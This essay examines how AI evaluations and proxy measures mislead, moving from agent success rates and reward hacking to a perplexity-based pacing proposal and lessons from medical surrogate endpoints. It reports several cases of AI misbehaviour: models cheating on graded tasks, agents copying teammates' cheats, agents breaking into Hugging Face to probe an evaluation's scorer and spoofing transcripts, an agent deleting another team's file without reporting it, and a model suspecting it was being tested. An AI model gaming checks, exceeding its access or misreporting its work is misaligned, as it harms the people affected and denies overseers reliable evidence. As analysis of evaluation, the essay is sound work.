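OpenAI has published success rates for agents doing its own researchers' work, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

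The averages don't show how much results differ between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching for problems while a model was being trained, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In the invented one-hour example, these rates give expected times of 38 minutes for the monitoring and 70 minutes for the code. Someone with one task of each kind would need 120 minutes by hand, 108 using AI for both, and 98 using AI only for the monitoring.

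Knowing what to delegate is therefore very useful, and OpenAI's researchers may have been getting better at it. OpenAI cautions that the researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Better delegation still benefits the researchers.

A success rate of 46% also leaves out the time spent prompting and checking. If prompting and checking take 25 minutes on a three-hour task, the expected time is about two hours, a saving of an hour. If prompting and checking grow in proportion to the task and take 75 minutes, the saving is only eight minutes at the same success rate. The rate also doesn't show how soon a researcher notices that an agent has failed, or how much of the failed work is usable.

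Deciding what counts as success is difficult too. For an earlier set of figures, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI had an AI system judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If a judge marks 40 tasks as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain, leaving out the uncertain 20 gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

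In other ways the figures understate how useful the agents are. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who gives an agent one hint and gets back a day's work has saved a lot of time, but the task doesn't count as completed unaided. Agents also saved time for people who weren't using them. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them.

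OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. But the trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with users' own estimates. The agents are also expensive. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. That is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, twice what METR paid experienced developers in 2025.

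One way to account for all this time and effort is to measure how fast a whole company progresses, since checking and failed attempts slow it down. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, which suggests that AI now saves developers time overall, at least at a company that builds it. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on benchmarks, so it may not apply to research with less clearly defined goals.

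### Mistakes that checking misses

The break-even calculation assumes that the person catches every failure, but some errors may not be found until after the work is published. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day, and more later in the month.

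Missed mistakes can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose the AI in the one-hour example succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100, and the person catches 15 of the 20 failures. If each of the other five takes four hours to fix later, the average time per task rises from 34 minutes to 46. AI still saves time, but someone other than the person who handed over the task may have to fix the mistakes. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes people make when they work by hand.

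More reliable agents would reduce the time spent on failures, but not the time spent on prompting and checking. At 25 minutes per task, a person can hand over and check at most 19 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers already averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. To get through more work, they have to check less of it or check it faster. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, which removes most of the work of reading the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Software tests are nearly as quick, but they miss many of the faults that make maintainers reject a patch.

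## When models or their makers aim at the measure

A quick test is most reliable when nobody stands to gain from the score. AI developers gain a great deal from high scores and train their models by rewarding them for scoring well, so both developers and models can end up aiming at the score instead of the work it is meant to measure.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a little too strong. When a school drills its pupils for an exam, their marks rise faster than their knowledge, but they usually learn something, and the marks still separate strong pupils from weak ones.

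A score depends on ability, but also on luck, familiarity with the questions and how answers are marked. People who want a higher score will change whichever of these is easiest to change. An AI system's score can therefore mislead because someone picked the luckiest of many results, because the developer trained the model for that test, or because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

### Picking the highest of many scores

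Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, and each would get 70% of all possible questions right. The company tests each version on 100 questions. Most scores will land within about five points of 70%, differing only by luck, and the highest score will be about 79% on average. The company could release that version and advertise its score without cheating, but the model is no better than the other 19 and would average 70% on new questions.

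A longer test reduces the problem. With 1,000 questions, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 73%. Versions of the same model also tend to get the same questions right, so real scores would vary less than in this example. The company can remove the bias by choosing the winner on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

### Training for the test

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions, as happened with SWE-bench. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores mix exam skill with the ability to handle new problems. Deleting the test questions from the training data isn't enough to separate the two, because paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions may remain.

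Song and colleagues audited models for signs that they remembered leaked test material. In some runs, one copy of a model passed a whole exam question to another copy, which answered it. In others, one or more copies first deleted parts of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. Several models sometimes did better on the damaged questions, which should have been harder to answer. The researchers think the reworded fragments triggered memories of the leaked material. The audit used only 100 questions, so a gain of a few points could be luck, especially since each model had several chances to show one.

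Rebuilding a test with unfamiliar material is more direct. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that the model scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

Some training for tests is harmless. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, and uses these to predict scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code. A programmer may want that, and the coding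 score misleads only a buyer who takes it as a sign of general ability.

### Models that cheat

Unlike a replanted finger, a model can learn how its work is graded. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an attempt scores well without doing the task properly, training reinforces that too. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

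Cheating can greatly inflate a score. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and checked the records for cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Instructions not to cheat helped. The harshest ones cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after such an instruction.

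In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

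An average of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the rest. A company choosing an agent would want to know which, because it could avoid two kinds of task more easily than it could watch for occasional cheating everywhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the tracker from becoming a target but makes the tracker harder for outsiders to check.

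Gray Swan's results for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to whether a model will cheat. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found cheating when it tested models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder quotes AISI's view that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not by capability alone. If that is right, developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train their models.

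Cheating rates are hard to measure. AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants a shortcut in each task and has a program detect whether the model uses it. The count is then reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may also find one that nobody planted.

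Agents can pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

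The 33% is probably too high for ordinary work, because agents could have taken the instruction as permission to do whatever passed the tests. The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence. On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*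 (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across the evaluation, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers.

These agents kept going after they had the answers, apparently because they expected an answer to count only if the scorer accepted how they had got it. The investigators inferred this motive from records, and they looked mainly at one week that OpenAI had chosen.

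### Suspecting a test, and changing its conditions

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The 96% should be compared with how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If that figure is also 96%, the suspicion doesn't help the model tell tests from real work. If it is 5%, the model could behave well in nearly every test and differently in most real jobs. Considering the possibility of a test doesn't mean acting on it, but the higher the figure is in tests, the less reassuring a good result is about behaviour outside them.

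Scores can also differ widely without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap, scoring 99.9% according to OpenAI and 63% according to the testers, noze reports.

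Both of the newer scores are correct. The 100% shows what the model can do with software built to suit it, which matters to a customer who will have that software. The 70.3%, from the standard setup, is the one to use for comparing models. If a rival scored 80% on that setup, comparing it with the 100% would make it look 20 points worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, when it was about 10 points better.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

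In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much weightier use for a proxy. He suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, to help decide when AI developers should stop and wait.

A model predicts text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, average their natural logarithms, reverse the sign and take the exponential:

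perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Suppose the model gave four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.04, or about 2.83, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually quote the 1.04, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

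OpenAI measures loss on code from its own systems that it has kept out of the training data. It does this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

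*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Perplexity could serve as a warning even when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, whereas a test for a particular danger is useful only if someone has thought of that danger. Pachocki expects models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to have more transformative abilities, be harder to audit, and be more aware of being tested.

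That level may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

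### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, lists them: loss doesn't show gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

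Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's own index of capability, on which higher is better:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The index seems related to the multi-benchmark index that grew out of Ho and colleagues' work. If so, Kaplan is using one proxy to show that another is incomplete, but faults in the index alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

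OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have allowed GPT-5.2 as well.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds at the leading companies, but if it does, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

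To game a limit on pre-training perplexity, a developer has to make the model look worse at predicting text than it is, which is the opposite of gaming a benchmark. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

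An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a smaller change could be enough to hide progress. Suppose a developer lowers the probability of one token in every thousand from a half to one in a billion. This adds about 0.02 to the loss, which cancels nearly a year of progress at the old rate, but the model would be almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

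Honest developers could also get different numbers. Suppose two models give a word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word equally well. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. The companies also test on different code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set.

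Kaplan's concern about shifting training is the hardest to address. If developers cannot improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to the reply quoted in The Rupture Brief. Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which models learn to cheat. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Limiting one proxy could therefore increase the pressure on others.

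Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They expect developers to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, which could cause a sudden jump if someone broke it, but they think the delay would be worth it. They would also prefer to limit research into those methods.

The two companies disagree less than it may appear. Pachocki acknowledged in his post that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, and he proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. The evidence supports using perplexity as one of several warning signs, with someone independent checking it. If it were the only limit, it would leave out too much, and each developer would be checking its own results.

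### Gaming an outcome measure

Outcome measures can be gamed too. A hospital can raise the share of its replanted fingers that are useful by turning away difficult injuries, and an AI company can improve its results by surveying only the customers who stayed. If 100 firms buy a system, 40 stop using it within a year and 45 of the remaining 60 say it saves them time, the company can report that it helps 75% of its users, even though it helped only 45% of its buyers.

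An AI agent can also achieve the outcome someone asked for in a way that harms someone else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had freed the space, so measuring the outcome more carefully would not have exposed the problem, and someone would have had to ask the other team.

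Records of outcomes are only as trustworthy as the people and systems able to change them. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed. If an agent can edit the log that records whether its work succeeded, an outcome taken from that log is as open to manipulation as any test score.

Users' opinions are harder for a system to falsify, but it can easily influence them. A chatbot can earn better ratings by agreeing with people, and Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for this sycophancy. The health workers in Kano liked the model's feedback even though it did their patients little good and nobody had trained the model to win their approval.

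Outcomes such as a patient's recovery after two weeks are harder to target, partly because they are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can run a coding test millions of times while training a model, but cannot phone millions of patients and wait two weeks for each answer. Ratings that arrive within seconds are as easy to train on as a benchmark.

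## Where the surgical precedent carries over to AI and where it fails

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Ellenberg (1993) gives the example of blood pressure in *Surrogate endpoints*. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a company with a new blood pressure drug only has to show that blood pressure falls. Statisticians have rules for when such a substitution is safe, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI.

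### The CAST heart-drug trial

Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and some drugs suppress them. Doctors gave these drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year when nobody knew whether the drugs helped them live longer (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths. Researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and in 75% of them a drug suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, in which 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped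 the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on those drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Every patient in the comparison had responded well, judged by the surrogate. Many of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, so the drugs probably caused dangerous rhythms while suppressing milder ones. Suppressing the beats wasn't necessary for staying alive either, since 703 of the 725 placebo patients survived the follow-up without the drugs. A finger's survival is a safer surrogate than beat suppression because a dead finger can't work, but survival can still mislead.

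### Prentice's rule

In the same year as the CAST report, Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict rule for when a measure counts as a surrogate. Once you know how a patient did on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had should not help you predict the true outcome any better.

In an invented example, surgeons using their usual vein repair keep 70 of 100 replanted fingers alive, and 42 of the 70 (60%) are useful. A new repair keeps 80 alive. If 60% of those are useful too, the total rises to 48, and the increase in survival reflects the whole benefit. But if the new repair takes longer and only half of the surviving fingers are useful, the total falls to 40 even though more fingers survive.

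Survival is a poor surrogate for function when deciding how quickly to operate, as the delayed operations in Hong Kong showed. It is even worse for comparing replantation with amputation. Amputation leaves no replanted finger to survive, so replantation always scores higher, yet patients in Tampere reported no advantage from it. Survival is much better for comparing two ways of joining a vein, provided both treat nerves and tendons the same way.

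*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* sets out four conditions that researchers often use to test Prentice's rule. The treatment must improve the true outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the true outcome must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must disappear after adjustment for the surrogate. Neither trial of AI Consult in Nairobi established the first condition, that patients did better, so nobody can yet say whether better notes are a valid surrogate for better health.

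*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic. A more practical approach is to collect many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. DeMets and colleagues describe such an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but across the trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). Doctors who knew only that a drug shrank tumours would often have been wrong about how much longer it kept patients alive.

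### Benchmarks as surrogates

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this theory to companies that change their AI products. A company can score a change with its own tests, known as evals, or run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. The A/B test is slower but measures what users do.

Prentice's rule is hard to check for AI because an eval scores a model's answers while the outcome happens to a person, so no single unit has both. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, instead asks whether past changes that raised the eval score also improved the outcome. In one invented example, a company runs an AI support agent, and the effects of past changes on the eval explain 60% of the variation in their effects on customers. The company will accept a 10% chance that a change it releases does no good or makes things worse. It can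 then release any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points and drop any that lowers it by 3.02 or more. About 20% of changes meet one of these thresholds, and the other 80% still need an A/B test even though the eval is fairly good.

Real evals can be much worse. Schultzberg used 183 experiments in which a website had tried two headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. By the same rule, a new headline would have to score 134 points higher than the old one, but the scale stops at 100. The result is weak evidence about evals in general, because clarity is an odd thing to rate when the aim is clicks, but it does show that measuring the wrong thing precisely doesn't help.

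A biased judge can reverse a result. If an AI judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version than from the old one, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias.

Better benchmarks could close part of the gap between scores and outcomes. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the Oxford study in which volunteers used chatbots to identify medical conditions. They changed the set-up one step at a time:

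| Conditions | Correct | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the case, and the model answers once | 95% | |
| Volunteers write the case, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Volunteers and the model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Volunteers decide what the condition is | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark built from real conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the fall. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, and learning that requires studying people. Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not apply elsewhere, and that the split between the 12 and the 19 depends on which condition changes first.

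### Necessity and the response to measurement

Multiplying the survival rate of replanted fingers by the share of survivors that are useful gives the success rate per attempt, because a finger that dies cannot be useful. The same method works nearly as well for software patches, since a patch that fails its tests is almost never useful. It does not work for most benchmarks, because a model can fail them and still be useful. A school choosing a model to write to parents, for example, would reject useful ones if it shortlisted by mathematics scores.

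The biggest difference between the two fields is that developers can train an AI model for the test used to measure it, which no one can do with a replanted finger.

This means an old correlation between scores and usefulness may not last. Suppose last year's models with higher coding scores also wrote better software. If developers then start training directly for the coding test, scores will rise and the correlation may weaken. In contrast, a surgeon who learned in 1995 that repairing two veins works better than repairing one can still rely on that finding.

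### Comparators and time

Surgeons compare replantation with revision amputation, which hasn't changed much. The equivalent comparison for AI is with people working without it, and METR found that people willing to do that are getting harder to find. If people lose skills because they rely on AI, their unaided work also becomes a poor guide to how they would have worked had they never used it. Sometimes the alternative to using AI is that nobody does the job. A small charity might use AI to translate leaflets that it could never have paid anyone to translate, so the relevant comparison is with having no translation rather than with a professional's work.

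Time is a bigger obstacle. A patient may keep a replanted finger for life, so it makes sense to wait 18 months to see how well it works. By the time a journal published the Oxford study, people were already using newer models, and the link between a score and an outcome may not hold for those models. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate valid for one drug may mislead for another, even in the same class. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a moving target because the models, the data and the uses all keep changing.

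Outcome studies of old models are still worth doing, because people change more slowly than models. The Oxford volunteers left out important symptoms, and people will probably do the same with next year's chatbot. A study that records how a tool failed will stay useful longer than one that reports only its failure rate.

### Burden, purpose and selection

A patient who accepts replantation bears most of the burden and gets most of the benefit, though relatives may have to help at home. The patient can also refuse, even if there are only hours to decide. With AI, the burden and the benefit often fall on different people. A programmer saves time by submitting an AI-written patch, but a maintainer has to spend time reviewing it. An employee may have to use a system that a manager chose. Asking only the person who gave the AI the task, as a surgeon asks the patient, would miss these burdens.

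Hands do many things, but most people want similar things from them, so a questionnaire such as the DASH covers much of what matters. No similar questionnaire could cover a model that writes software, tutors children and answers questions about chest pain. Researchers can design a good outcome measure for each of these jobs, but a hospital or a school would learn very little from an average of the results.

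The surgical lesson about selection carries over almost unchanged. A hospital can improve its success rate by turning away difficult injuries, and an AI company can improve its own by counting only the tasks that users chose to hand over. Schultzberg found a related problem in companies that release changes on the strength of an eval. They stop running A/B tests on those changes, so they won't find out if the eval stops predicting what users do. Schultzberg proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of these changes anyway. A hospital could similarly follow a random sample of everyone who arrives with a severed finger, including patients whose fingers it decides not to replant.

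### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

When surgeons count living fingers, everyone agrees on what a living finger is, but people disagree about what reasoning or harmlessness is. AI evaluation therefore has a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the abstract quality the test is supposed to measure.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. As an example of how a convenient set of questions can mislead, they describe an exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

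Desai and colleagues tested construct validity by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning often agreed as closely as two tests of reasoning. Bad tests may not fully explain these results, since a model that knows more may also reason better, and bias can take several unrelated forms. But a buyer who sees a good score for "bias" can't assume that another bias test would give the same result.

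Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the quality being measured, sampling the questions properly, checking for leaked answers and analysing errors. These would make benchmarks better at measuring abilities but would do less to meet the other conditions, because even a perfectly valid test of medical knowledge includes no patients, no comparator and no record of how long users spent. The recommendation that comes closest to meeting them is to justify a benchmark by its real-world applications, which is easier than running an outcome study.

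### Measuring effects on people

Mondal and Bhardwaj go further in their 2026 position paper, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They blame the gap between scores and usefulness on three failures, all of which also occurred in surgery:

| Failure | What it means | Surgical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | People treat an easy measure as if it were the real goal | Counting living fingers as successes |
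| Temporal collapse | People mistake a result on the day for a lasting one | Judging a finger in its first week |
| Distributional concealment | An average hides groups who do badly or well | Small average gains in FRANCHISE, but large ones for hands that had lost the thumb and at least two fingers |

Their evidence is 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. They conclude that the gap is systematic, but they don't report how many deployments they looked at to find these cases. The cases show that failures happen in several fields, but we can't tell from them how common failures are, just as we couldn't tell how often replantation fails from a list of replanted fingers that ended up stiff.

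Their remedy is to list the people affected and their goals, define what improvement means for each group, work out how the AI might help or harm them, and then measure the change over time. This deals well with burden and purpose. In their invented example, a company is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The assistant helps senior engineers but harms junior ones and makes security reviews worse, which an average would hide.

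The baseline needs more care. Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as a person's capability after using the AI minus their capability before. "Before" can mean either what the person could do at the start or what they could do now without help. Suppose a junior programmer finishes 40 tasks a month when she starts using an assistant. A year later she finishes 60 with it and 45 without it. She has gained 20 tasks by the first definition and 15 by the second. But if similar programmers who never had the assistant now finish 55, it is adding only 5 tasks a month, and without it she would be 10 behind them. The paper also recommends comparing people with and without AI, which matters more than the before-and-after formula.

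Mondal and Bhardwaj also know that following people for a year is slow. They suggest using simulated users to predict the results within days, after checking the simulations against data from real deployments. But a simulated user is another proxy, and the real data will come from older models. They accept that simulations shouldn't be enough to approve a system, which seems right. Simulations could still help researchers decide which harms to look for first.

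*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on simulated users. It tested ten models on 809 measures of behaviour that experts or earlier benchmarks classify as good or bad for people. In each conversation, one AI plays a teenager or an adult for six turns, the tested model replies, and another AI judges the replies. For example, helping a student to reason towards an answer counts as good and doing the work without explaining it as bad. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

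ImpactBench improves on single-question tests because some faults appear only as a conversation goes on. The ImpactBench paper cites a study in which 15 models did about 39% worse when they received the same instructions over several turns instead of all at once. But despite its name, ImpactBench doesn't measure impact on humans. No student takes part, so nobody finds out whether a student learned anything, and the results aren't compared with what happens without AI. Using it is like checking whether a surgeon followed good practice, which is useful if good practice leads to replanted hands that work well. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves want future evaluations to connect behaviour with validated human outcomes.

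Developers can train for ImpactBench too. Its criteria and results are open, so outsiders can check them, but a developer can also use them to train a model to show the right behaviour in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

Developers still have good reason to use narrow tests. A developer may try dozens of small changes in a week, and no outcome study could evaluate them that quickly. von Laszewski and colleagues list repeatability, fairness and low cost among the qualities of a good benchmark, and all three are hard to achieve in outcome studies. Nguyen (2026) adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can test a system on every possible input, so some sample has to represent the rest. A shared benchmark also lets researchers compare methods directly and keep the ones that work.

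Narrow tests are especially useful for finding the cause of a failure. If patients do no better with a chatbot, the cause could be the model's lack of knowledge, the questions it asked, or the patients' decision to ignore it. The Oxford researchers could rule out a lack of knowledge only because they had also tested the models alone. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. Testing them on photographs of cows on beaches exposes this weakness at once, while a trial on farms might never have done so.

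Mondal and Bhardwaj also defend benchmarks for tracking progress and for low-stakes uses, and they call good benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness. "Necessary" is too strong for a general benchmark. But a developer needs a quick test before trying a new medical chatbot on patients, and the best choice is a test of a step the task requires.

### Dangers that nobody can wait to observe

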